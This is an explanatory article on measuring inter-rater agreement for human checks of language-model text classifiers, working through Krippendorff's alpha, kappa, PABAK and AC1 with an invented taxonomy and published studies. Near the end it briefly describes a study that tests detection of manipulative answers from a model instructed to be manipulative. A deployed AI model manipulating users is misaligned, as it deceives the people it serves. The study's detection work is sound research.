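# Low agreement among lay raters of fine-grained taxonomy labels, and how to read evaluations of AI classifiers that rest on it

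## The rating task and the words used to describe agreement

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same items independently reach the same judgements. Researchers measure it wherever they use human judgement as data, and they now also use it to check how well a language model sorts texts into categories. The model assigns each of a large number of texts to a category from a detailed list, and people mark whether the category fits for a sample of those texts. Many of these raters have no training in the subjects the categories cover, and they often disagree with one another. A reader of such an evaluation has to work out whether the disagreement is evidence that the model sorted the texts badly, and usually can't tell from the agreement figure alone.

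Classifying text on a large scale is already routine. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to classify 175,274 prompts from users of M365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, by user intent. The model chose a broad intent in one pass and a narrower one in a second. For privacy reasons, nobody could read the prompts to check the labels, and the team refined the model's instructions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When people can read the texts, they might check the labels as in this invented example.

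### An invented example

A firm that runs a general-purpose chat assistant wants to know what its customers use it for. It draws up a taxonomy, a tree of categories in which broad categories divide into narrower ones.

| Parent category | Leaf categories |
|---|---|
| Health | Symptoms; Medicines; Diet and exercise; Mental health; Health services |
| Money | Tax; Loans and debt; Saving and investing; Household budgets; Insurance |
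| Computing | Writing code; Fixing code; Device faults; Spreadsheets; Passwords and security |
| Writing | Drafting; Editing; Summarising; Translation; Finding ideas |

The 20 narrow categories, called leaves, have no subdivisions. The broad category directly above a leaf is its parent. A language model assigns one leaf to each customer message.

The firm then draws 200 messages at random and shows each one, with its label, to three lay raters. A lay rater is someone who judges labels without training in the subject the categories describe, so a tax accountant is a lay rater for the leaf "Medicines". Each rater marks each label "wrong", "partly right" or "right". All three follow the same codebook, a set of written definitions and rules. One rule puts the side effects of a medicine under "Medicines", not "Symptoms", even if the customer has not connected them to the medicine.

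A shared codebook gives raters less room to disagree, but they can still apply it differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers applied the codebook from an earlier part of the study and agreed less with the human coders from that part than language models did.

### Choosing a label and rating a label

The firm's study used label rating, in which the rater scores a category that someone or something else has proposed. The firm could instead have used label choice, in which the rater sees the message and the list of 20 leaves, without the model's answer, and picks one. That would have shown where people would put the message themselves, rather than whether they would accept the model's label. People can accept a label that they would never have picked, so label rating is an easier test for the model.

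Evaluators use label choice to produce reference labels, which are the labels they score a classifier against, whether or not those labels are correct. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had a language model classify them in several ways. To check two of the classifications, each with three categories, one author labelled a sample by hand, using the definitions in the model's instructions but without seeing its answers. This author read Urdu and Portuguese conversations in English translation. After the pair dropped ambiguous cases, 194 conversations remained. The model matched the author on 88% of them in separating work, coursework and personal use. That figure is accuracy relative to one informed person's reading, on a sample without the cases that person found hardest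 to place. The hand-labelling did not cover the study's 24-topic taxonomy.

The wording of the question matters a good deal when people rate labels. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, people checked 150 conversations that a model had sorted into a hierarchy of work tasks. They judged the assigned task "acceptable" for 95.3% of conversations at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the most detailed level. A separate check used a different set of five labels, describing how the user worked with the assistant, and the assigned label was judged the best one in 90.7% of cases. The percentages are not comparable because the category systems differ, but "acceptable" is an easier standard to meet than "best". It may also be a fairer standard at the detailed level, where the study found pairs of tasks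 with nearly the same meaning, such as two that both describe diagnosing computer faults.

Other evaluators ask for a degree of fit. In *PROXANN*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to read a group of documents that an algorithm had put together, name the category themselves, and then score from 1 to 5 how well a document fitted it. In *LLMTaxo*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had both people and GPT-4 assess topics that a model had generated for social media claims at three levels of detail.

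Label rating is practical for a firm that hires lay raters because judging one proposed label takes less effort than searching a list of 20. But when a rater marks a label "wrong", the firm does not learn which leaf would have been right, so it cannot see which categories the model confuses. A rater who sees the model's answer may also lean towards it.

A third design asks the rater to choose between the model's label and one drawn at random from the same taxonomy. TnT-LLM, a 2024 paper, measured label accuracy this way. It introduced a method for building taxonomies with language models, and Counts and colleagues also used that method. In the invented taxonomy, 15 of the 19 possible alternatives belong to a different parent, so a rater would often compare something like "Fixing code" with "Insurance". A model that regularly picked the second-best label would still do well, because its label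 only has to fit better than a random one.

### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs that give the same item the same value. If two of the firm's three raters mark a label "right" and the third marks it "partly right", one of the three pairs matches, so raw agreement on that message is one third. The study's raw agreement is the average over all 200 messages.

The calculation needs at least two raters per item, which some large evaluations lack. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four trained annotators labelled 12,980 conversational records under schemes that included 14 intents and 156 sub-intents. Only one annotator labelled each record, so the paper could score its models against the human labels but could not calculate agreement between the annotators.

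Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it overstates consistency because some matches happen by luck. Two raters who never read the messages and pick one of the three marks at random will still match on about a third of them. If they instead mark "right" eight times in ten and split their other marks evenly, still without reading, they will match on about 66%. Raters picking at random from 20 leaves would match only one time in 20. Two studies can therefore report the same raw agreement even if the raters in one read far more carefully.

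For this reason researchers usually correct the figure for chance. They estimate how often the raters would match if their marks had no connection to the items, then calculate how much of the gap between that rate and perfect agreement the raters closed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean the raters matched less often than chance would produce. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, notes that raw agreement remains a useful baseline and that researchers often report it beside a corrected figure.

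Correcting for chance can greatly change how consistent raters appear. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two authors labeled 300 conversations by whether the assistant had completed the user's task, partially completed it or not completed it. They agreed on 62% of labels, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement between two raters, was 0.25. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people chose among 25 fine-grained topics for 100 user prompts. They agreed on 73%, and kappa was 0.70. The raw figures are 11 percentage points apart, but the kappa values suggest weak consistency in the first case and fairly good consistency in the second. The published numbers imply that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement on the completion scale and 10% on the topics.

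Krippendorff's alpha, which evaluators often report for lay ratings, applies the same idea to disagreement by comparing the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that random pairing would produce. It also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies where each crowd worker sees only part of the sample.

### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is the degree to which other raters following the same instructions would reproduce the ratings, and validity is the degree to which the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Agreement figures are evidence about reliability. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" in this sense when they test software engineering taxonomies in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*. Several language models each assign a leaf to the same item, and reliability is how consistent their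 assignments are. The procedure does not check whether the leaf is correct.

Two messages from the firm's sample show how reliability and validity come apart.

A customer writes, "Both my ankles have swollen up since I went on amlodipine. Is it the heat?" The model files the message under "Symptoms". All three lay raters read it as a question about swollen ankles and mark the label "right". Amlodipine is a blood-pressure drug and ankle swelling is a common side effect, so a pharmacist applying the codebook would have put the message under "Medicines". Raw agreement on this message is perfect, although all three ratings are wrong.

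Another customer writes, "Give me an Excel formula for the monthly payment on my car loan." The model labels this "Spreadsheets". One rater marks the label "right", because the customer wants a formula. The second marks it "partly right", because the message is also about a loan. The third thinks the message is mainly about the loan and marks the label "wrong". The codebook has no rule for messages that fit two categories. No two raters agree, but all three marks are defensible, as either leaf would have been.

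James notes that raters can agree closely because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Such ambiguity is common in real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had their model sort conversations by whether users ask for information, delegate a task or express themselves. The author who labelled the sample agreed with only 35% of the model's "expressive" labels. The researchers attribute this to conversations that combine a personal disclosure with a concrete request, which is plausible, but a single rater cannot confirm it. A second person's labels would have helped to show how many mismatches were model errors and how many were messages like the one about the car loan.

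### Causes of low agreement, and two uses for the ratings

Low agreement among the firm's raters could come from four sources, and more than one may operate at once.

The ratings may be lopsided. If the model is usually right, raters will mark most labels "right", chance agreement will be high, and a few disagreements will sharply lower a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. In *SCALE* (2026), experts judged labels from a scientific taxonomy; 82% of their ratings were "true", and kappa was 0.19.

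The categories may be too fine for people to separate consistently. "Writing code" and "Fixing code", for example, are easier to confuse than "Computing" and "Health". Nakashima and colleagues found that agreement tended to fall at deeper layers of a taxonomy even when the raters were language models.

Raters may lack subject knowledge. This led them to make the same mistake on the amlodipine message, but they would have disagreed if one of them had happened to take the drug.

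The middle rating, "partly right", may be ambiguous. One rater may use it for a label with the right parent category but the wrong leaf, another for a message with two topics, and a third for any label they feel unsure about.

These problems need different remedies. Hiring pharmacists would help with the swollen ankles example, but not with a sample in which nine out of ten labels are correct.

How much low agreement matters also depends on what the firm wants the ratings for. It may want to judge a single label, for instance to decide whether to correct the record of one customer's message, or to estimate the classifier's overall accuracy, the share of all messages it labels correctly. A rater's mistakes can cancel out in the overall estimate when they run in both directions, but each one is still a wrong verdict on a single message. Suppose that the model has labelled 160 of the 200 messages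 correctly and, setting the middle rating aside, that one rater wrongly rejects 16 good labels and wrongly accepts 16 bad ones. The rater has accepted 160 labels, so the estimate of overall accuracy is 80%, which is correct, although 32 of the individual verdicts are wrong. If the rater instead accepts every good label and 32 of the 40 bad ones, the number of wrong verdicts is again 32 but the estimate rises to 96%.

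Overall accuracy also depends on which messages the raters saw. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* drew its 300 conversations equally from the three labels the model had assigned, because the model rarely marked a task as not completed. On that sample, one author agreed with the model on 52% of conversations and the other on 39%. Reweighting the sample to match how often the model used each label across the full collection raised the estimates to 72% and 81%, respectively, which reversed which author agreed with the model more often.

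## How Krippendorff's alpha is calculated

The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts or images into categories and researchers draw conclusions from the results. The formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole study, regardless of item. If the observed disagreement is half the expected disagreement, alpha is 0.5. The distance is a number that the distance function assigns to each kind of mismatch. The simplest function assigns 1 to every mismatch.

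### Building the coincidence matrix

Alpha for a small study can be calculated by hand. Suppose two of the firm's lay raters mark 100 of the model's labels as follows.

| Marks from the two raters | Number of labels |
|---|---|
| Both "right" | 70 |
| Both "partly right" | 5 |
| Both "wrong" | 5 |
| One "right", one "partly right" | 14 |
| One "partly right", one "wrong" | 4 |
| One "right", one "wrong" | 2 |

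The raters gave the same mark to 80 labels, so raw agreement is 80%.

The next step is to arrange the ratings in a coincidence matrix, a square table that counts pairs of ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, enters each pair twice, once in each order. A label with one "right" and one "partly right" adds 1 to the cell in the "right" row and "partly right" column, and 1 to the cell in the "partly right" row and "right" column. A label that both raters marked "right" adds 2 to the right/right cell, so the 70 such labels add 140.

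| | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 140 | 14 | 2 | 156 |
| Partly right | 14 | 10 | 4 | 28 |
| Wrong | 2 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 156 | 28 | 16 | 200 |

Each row total is the number of times the two raters together used that mark. The matrix does not record who gave which mark, because alpha treats raters as interchangeable.

Both kinds of disagreement come from this matrix. Write o(c,k) for the number in the cell where row c meets column k, n(c) and n(k) for the totals of the two marks, n for the grand total and d(c,k) for the distance between the marks. Then

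Dₒ = [sum of o(c,k) × d(c,k)] / n

Dₑ = [sum of n(c) × n(k) × d(c,k)] / [n × (n − 1)]

where each sum runs over all the cells. The n − 1 is there because, after someone draws one of the 200 ratings, 199 remain to pair it with.

If every mismatch counts as 1, Dₒ is (14 + 14 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 200, or 0.20. Dₑ is 2 × (156 × 28 + 156 × 16 + 28 × 16) / (200 × 199), or 0.367. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.367, or 0.46. This is far below the 80% raw agreement, mainly because 156 of the 200 ratings are "right", so random pairs would often match.

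An item with m ratings gives m × (m − 1) ordered pairs. Krippendorff weights each pair by 1/(m − 1), so that every rating adds exactly 1 to the grand total, however many raters there are. Suppose three raters mark a message "right", "right" and "partly right". Each of the six ordered pairs then counts as one half. The two matching pairs add 1 to the right/right cell, and the four mixed pairs add 1 to the right/partly right cell and 1 to the partly right/right cell.

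The same rule deals with missing ratings. If one of three raters skips a message, m is 2 for that message. If two skip it, the remaining rating has nothing to pair with and is left out. Krippendorff's example has four observers and 12 items. Of the 48 possible ratings, seven are missing and one cannot be paired, which leaves 40 for the matrix. The calculation ignores why a rating is missing. If lay raters skip the messages they find hardest, alpha will probably be higher than if everyone had answered.

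### Nominal, ordinal and interval distances

The value of 0.46 is calculated with the nominal distance function, which counts all mismatches equally. This function suits unordered categories, such as the 20 leaves of the firm's taxonomy. On a scale from "wrong" to "right", it doesn't account for some marks being closer together than others.

The interval function gives each level a number and squares the difference between the numbers. If "wrong" is 1, "partly right" is 2 and "right" is 3, a mismatch between neighbouring levels counts as 1 and a mismatch between "right" and "wrong" counts as 4. On the 100 labels, Dₒ rises to 0.26 and Dₑ to 0.744, so alpha is 0.65. The function assumes that "partly right" lies halfway between the other two levels, which may not hold if raters use "partly right" to mean different things.

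Krippendorff's ordinal function uses only the order of the levels and how often raters used them. To get the distance between two levels, it adds half the ratings at each of them to all the ratings at any level in between, then squares the sum. The distance from "wrong" to "partly right" is (8 + 14)², or 484. From "partly right" to "right" it is (14 + 78)², or 8,464, and from "wrong" to "right" it is (8 + 28 + 78)², or 12,996. Because so many ratings are "right", the distance from "partly right" to "right" is much larger than the distance from "wrong" to "partly right". The most common mismatch in the study is between "right" and "partly right", so it counts heavily, and alpha is 0.58.

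The ordinal and interval functions give similar results when raters use the levels more evenly. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, worked through a study in which five observers rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how likely each made a political challenger's victory seem. Nominal alpha was 0.48, while ordinal and interval alpha were both 0.76. Most mismatches were only one step apart, so the two functions that account for order gave much higher values than the nominal function.

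Evaluators also need to check which function their software uses for ordinal data. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, describes an R package and lists its ordinal function as the squared difference between ranks. On a three-level scale, this is the same as the interval function. For the 100 labels, it gives an ordinal alpha of 0.65, while the ordinal function in Krippendorff's guide gives 0.58.

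Recent evaluations of language models also have to choose a distance function. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had models score summaries from 1 to 5 in three separate runs and used alpha to measure how well each model agreed with itself. They replaced the benchmark's interval distance with an ordinal one so that a one-point difference would count less than a three-point difference, but interval distance already does that. Unlike an interval step, an ordinal step varies in size, at least in Krippendorff's version, depending on how often the raters used the levels on either side of it.

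### Why the same ratings give different values

Comparing the mismatches with the number that random pairing would produce in 100 labels makes it easier to see why the results differ.

| Mismatch | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Right / partly right | 14 | 21.9 |
| Partly right / wrong | 4 | 2.3 |
| Right / wrong | 2 | 12.5 |

The two raters split between "right" and "wrong" on only two labels, about a sixth of the number expected by chance. They were much worse at separating neighbouring levels, and they split between "partly right" and "wrong" more often than expected by chance. The interval function gives the most weight to splits between "right" and "wrong", which the raters were best at avoiding, so it produces a higher alpha than the nominal function.

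Merging two levels changes alpha in a similar way, because it sets the distance between them to zero. If the firm merges "partly right" and "wrong", the four mismatches between them disappear, raw agreement rises to 84%, and alpha rises to 0.54. If it merges "right" and "partly right" instead, 14 mismatches disappear and raw agreement rises to 94%, but alpha rises only to 0.59, because random pairs would now match about 85% of the time.

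The table below compares the five calculations, with the largest distance in each scaled to 1. Scaling does not affect alpha because it changes Dₒ and Dₑ by the same factor.

| Calculation | Right / partly right | Partly right / wrong | Right / wrong | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Right against the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Ordinal | 0.65 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Wrong against the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
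| Interval | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.65 |

Other distance functions would give values outside this range. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures, note that alpha works with any distance function that gives identical values a distance of zero. A function that counted only splits between "right" and "wrong" would give 0.84 on the firm's ratings. An evaluator who chose the function after seeing the results could raise alpha from 0.46 to 0.84 without collecting another rating, so evaluators should fix the distance function before they see the ratings and report which one they used.

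The intended use of the ratings should guide the choice. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta repeat Krippendorff's advice to test reliability for the distinctions that matter to the conclusions. If the firm plans to correct only the labels that raters mark "wrong", the relevant comparison is "wrong" against the rest, and the firm can say so in advance. Artstein and Poesio point out that merging levels afterwards is not the same as running a study with two levels. Without a middle option, raters would have to decide where to put the labels they now call "partly right", and they might disagree.

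How a study records its data can affect alpha even more than the distance function does. In one experiment by Artstein and Poesio, coders marked the stretch of a dialogue that an expression referred back to. When the researchers recorded the start of each stretch as a position in the whole dialogue, interval alpha was 0.998. When they recorded positions relative to the expression, alpha was 0.167 for the starts and 0.122 for the ends. The coders usually marked text close to the expression, so their marks were close together compared with the length of the dialogue, but not compared with the usual distance between an expression and the text it refers to.

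### Bootstrap confidence intervals

The firm's alpha comes from a sample of 100 labels, and a different sample would give a somewhat different value. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many new samples from the study's data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate alpha for each new sample, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

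Hughes resamples whole items and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. For nominal alpha on the 100 labels, each new sample of 100 contains 20 mismatched labels on average, and the middle 95% of samples contain between 12 and 28. Random pairing would produce 36.7 mismatches, so the 95% interval for alpha runs from 1 − 28/36.7 to 1 − 12/36.7, or from 0.24 to 0.67. A hundred labels are too few to tell whether these raters are very inconsistent or fairly consistent.

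Estimates of alpha from smaller studies are even less certain. Hughes also bootstrapped Krippendorff's example with 12 items, where nominal alpha is 0.74, and found an interval from 0.46 to 1. On one of the 12 items, the four observers chose four different values. Without that item, alpha would have been 0.86.

Hayes and Krippendorff resample pairs of ratings instead of whole items. For the 40 newspaper articles, they found an interval from 0.71 to 0.81 around the ordinal alpha of 0.76. They also used the resampled values to estimate the probability that the true alpha was below a chosen minimum. This probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. These probabilities are more useful than a test of whether alpha is above zero. Hayes and Krippendorff consider that test irrelevant because raters can agree better than chance and still be too inconsistent to rely on.

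However, their interval may be too narrow. When Hughes ran simulations of the bootstrap that Krippendorff recommended in 2016, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 74% of the time. A study that reports a confidence interval should therefore also report the method used to calculate it. Resampling items also keeps the same raters in every new sample, so the interval from 0.24 to 0.67 covers the uncertainty from the choice of labels but not from the choice of those two people.

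### How alpha relates to other coefficients

Several older coefficients also correct for chance, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it.

Scott's pi (1955) measures agreement between two raters on unordered categories. It pools both raters' ratings to estimate how often random pairs would match. Nominal alpha does the same, with a small correction for sample size. On the 100 labels, pi is 0.453 and alpha is 0.456. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two raters, and nominal alpha is almost equal to it in large samples with no missing ratings.

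Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own pattern of marks, so it can differ from alpha when one rater is more lenient than the other. González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*, give an example in which two people decided whether to include each of 15 studies in a literature review. One said yes to four studies and the other to nine. They agreed on 10 of the 15, or 67%. Scott's pi was 0.32, alpha was 0.34 and Cohen's kappa was 0.39. James describes nominal alpha for two raters as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but this example shows that it is not.

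Whether kappa's higher value is a fault depends on what the coefficient is for. Hayes and Krippendorff object that differences in how often raters use each category raise kappa, even though such differences are a sign of unreliable data. Artstein and Poesio agree that alpha and pi are better measures of whether other raters would reproduce the data. They see some value in kappa as evidence about the items on which raters agree, because a match between a lenient rater and a strict one is more convincing than one between two lenient raters. They also found that the choice rarely makes much difference in practice. In a study with 18 raters, alpha and a variant based on each rater's own pattern never differed beyond the third decimal place.

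For numerical ratings, the statistic most similar to alpha is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from differences between ratings of the same item. Hughes shows that interval alpha is the intraclass correlation in a standard statistical model in which each rating is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item and random error. Under this model, an interval alpha of 0.65 means that about 65% of the variation in the firm's ratings comes from differences between the labels.

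### Where the cut-offs come from

Evaluators often compare alpha with two cut-offs, 0.667 and 0.800, which both go back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. According to Reidsma and Carletta, Krippendorff justified 0.8 there by arguing that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is lower. Random coding errors often hide real correlations. The argument applied only to random disagreement, because errors that follow a pattern can produce a false correlation.

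Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff allowed only "highly tentative and cautious" conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.8. Computational linguists adopted both figures after a 1996 paper by Carletta, but dropped the caution as the rule spread. Krippendorff later became stricter, and the 2004 edition of the textbook described even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard".

Krippendorff also made the cut-off depend on how serious a mistake would be. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the text-analysis software company ATLAS.ti, summarises the advice in the 2019 edition. Researchers should aim for an alpha of 1, reject data below 0.667 and, in most cases, accept data at 0.800 or above. They should set a stricter limit if the results could put someone's life at risk. By that reasoning, the firm could accept a lower alpha for a rough picture of what customers ask about than for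 a system that decides which health messages a nurse should read.

A 1977 paper by Landis and Koch introduced a different convention, which gives verbal labels to ranges of kappa. Values below 0 are "poor", those up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Medical researchers often use these labels, and many evaluators also apply them to alpha. The positive bands divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal parts, regardless of what the data are for, so a rise from 0.59 to 0.61 changes the label but does not in itself make the data suitable for a new purpose.

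Krippendorff's cut-offs are less arbitrary, because 0.8 rests on an argument about using data to find correlations. The firm, however, wants to estimate the share of labels that are correct. Reidsma and Carletta similarly object to applying the rule to data for training and testing classifiers, because disagreement affects that use differently. Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured annotations of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cut-off can suit every purpose. They add that the usual rules of thumb don't apply when the distance function gives some mismatches more weight than others.

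For the 100 labels, the interval alpha of 0.65 is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. The nominal alpha of 0.46, from the same ratings, is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and unacceptable by Krippendorff's standard. An evaluation that reports only "substantial" agreement therefore omits what a reader most needs: the value of alpha, the distance function and how often raters used each mark.

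## Why lopsided ratings give a low alpha despite frequent agreement

Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is small when nearly all the ratings are the same. A few observed disagreements can then be almost as many as chance would produce, and alpha falls towards zero, which is known as the prevalence effect.

It can be large. In each of the two invented studies below, two raters mark 100 labels "right" or "wrong", with no middle option.

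| | Evenly split ratings | Lopsided ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Both "right" | 45 | 88 |
| Both "wrong" | 45 | 2 |
| One "right", one "wrong" | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatches expected by chance | 50.3 | 13.1 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Each pair of raters disagreed on 10 labels, which is a fifth of the disagreements expected by chance in the first study and about three quarters in the second.

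Alpha in the lopsided study also depends heavily on the two labels that both raters marked "wrong". If both raters had marked them "right", raw agreement would still be 90%, but alpha would be −0.05. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (Checco, Roitero and colleagues, 2017), a paper on measuring agreement among crowd workers, gives a more extreme example in which raters agree on 99 of 100 items. If they mark one of those 99 negative and the rest positive, alpha is 0.66. If they mark all 99 positive, alpha is 0.

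### How a better classifier can lower alpha

A good classifier makes the ratings of its labels lopsided. Suppose each of the firm's raters correctly judges 90% of good labels and 90% of bad ones, and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two raters are then both correct on 81% of labels and both mistaken on 1%, so they agree on 82%. The classifier's accuracy doesn't affect that figure, but it does affect how often the raters mark "right".

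| Classifier accuracy | Share of ratings marked "right" | Raw agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 74% | 82% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 82% | 82% | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 86% | 82% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 82% | 0.18 | 0 |

In the last row every label is correct, so every "wrong" is a rater's mistake. The raters make these mistakes independently, so alpha is 0 even though each rater is right nine times out of ten.

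Alpha can fall even while raw agreement rises. Suppose raters wrongly reject 5% of good labels and wrongly accept 30% of bad ones. As the classifier's accuracy goes from 50% to 95%, raw agreement rises from 74% to 89% because the raters see fewer bad labels, which they find harder to judge. Over the same range, alpha falls from 0.45 to 0.27.

A firm that replaces its classifier with a better one should therefore expect a lower alpha from the same raters, and it can't use alpha to compare how carefully people rated two classifiers of different accuracy.

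### PABAK and AC1

Some evaluators report other coefficients alongside kappa or alpha when ratings are lopsided. Two common ones are PABAK and AC1. Both have the familiar form

(raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

but they estimate chance agreement differently.

PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. For two marks it sets chance agreement at one half, however often the raters used each mark, so

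PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

This gives 0.80 for both studies with 90% raw agreement. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient extends the idea to q categories by setting chance agreement at 1/q. For the 100 labels that the firm's raters marked "right", "partly right" or "wrong", it gives 0.70, compared with a nominal alpha of 0.46.

For a given level of agreement, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient rises with the number of options on the scale, even if nobody uses some of them. Adding a fourth mark that no rater chose would raise the firm's 0.70 to 0.73. The statistician Gwet, in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, dismisses this objection to the coefficient, arguing that adding dummy categories to raise it would be malpractice. But an evaluator could include an option in good faith and find that raters hardly use it.

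Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. Its chance agreement is

[sum of π(k) × (1 − π(k))] / (q − 1)

where π(k) is the share of all ratings in category k. In the lopsided study, 93% of ratings are "right" and 7% are "wrong", so chance agreement is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07, or 0.130. AC1 is (0.90 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130), or 0.885. Alpha's chance agreement for the same ratings is 0.87. With two marks, AC1's chance agreement falls as the ratings become more lopsided, while alpha's rises.

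In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet reasons that raters classify easy, "textbook" cases without guessing, so they can match by luck only on hard ones. AC1 therefore multiplies the estimated share of ratings that are guesses by the probability that a guess produces a match, 1/q. In the lopsided study, the estimated share is 26%, and half of those guesses would match, which gives the 13%.

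The weak point of AC1 is that it estimates guessing from the distribution of the ratings alone. For the evenly split study, it puts the share of guesses at 100%, although the raters agreed on 90% of labels. Lopsided ratings can also involve a lot of guessing, because lay raters who do not understand a label may simply mark it "right". AC1 would then treat these uncertain ratings as easy cases.

PABAK and AC1 can both change with the classifier's accuracy even when the raters' skill stays the same. In the example where raters are always 90% accurate, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 as the classifier's accuracy goes from 50% to 95%. PABAK stays at 0.64 throughout, but only because the raters are equally good at judging good and bad labels.

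### Lopsided ratings in published evaluations

The kappa of 0.19 in *SCALE* is an example of the prevalence effect. The study added about 114,000 narrow research concepts to an existing taxonomy of scientific topics and used language models to tag papers with them. Twenty-two experts in 11 fields judged whether the concepts assigned to 110 papers were relevant, making 3,958 judgements in all. On average, they judged about 89% of the first five concepts on each paper relevant.

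Two experts covered each field. They agreed on 76% of the concepts they both rated, and 82% of the ratings were positive. All three of the study's coefficients can be reproduced from these two figures. Pairing ratings at random would give about 70% agreement, so kappa is 0.19. PABAK is 2 × 0.76 − 1, or 0.52. For AC1, chance agreement is about 30%, which gives 0.66.

The experts agreed less on rejections than on acceptances, so the higher coefficients do not mean that they were good at spotting bad labels. The published figures imply that when one expert rejected a concept, the other also rejected it about a third of the time, which is not much better than the 18% expected from random pairing. This share is called the specific agreement for rejections. For acceptances, it was about 85%. The ratings are good evidence that most of the concepts were relevant, but a single expert's rejection is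 weak evidence that a particular concept was not.

Lopsided ratings do not explain every low alpha, even within one study. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) asked 37 professional raters on a crowdsourcing platform whether chatbot messages showed certain human-like behaviours. Three people rated each of the 924 dialogue turns in the sample. The table shows three of the 13 behaviours. PABAK and the share of ratings that used the less common mark are calculated from the published figures.

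| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Alpha | Share of less common mark | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference to a human–AI relationship | 95.6% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.91 |
| Personal history | 87.5% | 0.62 | 21% | 0.75 |
| Empathy | 55.6% | 0.11 | 49% | 0.11 |

Relationship references and empathy have almost the same alpha for different reasons. Empathy ratings were split almost evenly between "present" and "absent", so the low alpha reflects disagreement about which messages showed empathy, not prevalence. Relationship references were so rare that 4% disagreement was close to what chance would produce. The PABAK of 0.91 is still misleading, because the high raw agreement came almost entirely from messages where nobody saw a reference. When one rater marked a relationship reference as present, another rater of the same message agreed only about one time in eight.

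Evaluators can also be too quick to blame lopsided ratings for a low alpha. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) tested a way to help language models detect manipulative answers. To check the test material, they had three paid participants from Prolific rate the answers to each of 130 questions. The raters saw three model answers per question, one from a model instructed to be manipulative, and picked the most and the least manipulative. Alpha for the ratings that recorded a single choice ranged from −0.03 to 0.04, with every 95% interval including zero. For the full ranking, it was 0.20.

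The alpha values were near zero mainly because raters agreed on individual questions about as often as they would have by chance (59% versus 60%). PABAK was only 0.18. The paper attributes the low values largely to lopsided ratings, because 72% of ratings ranked the manipulative answer as more manipulative than the ordinary one. But that share is only mildly lopsided, since random pairing would still produce about 40% disagreement, compared with 50% for evenly split ratings. With the same 72% share, raters who were right 90% of the time would have had an alpha of about 0.55.

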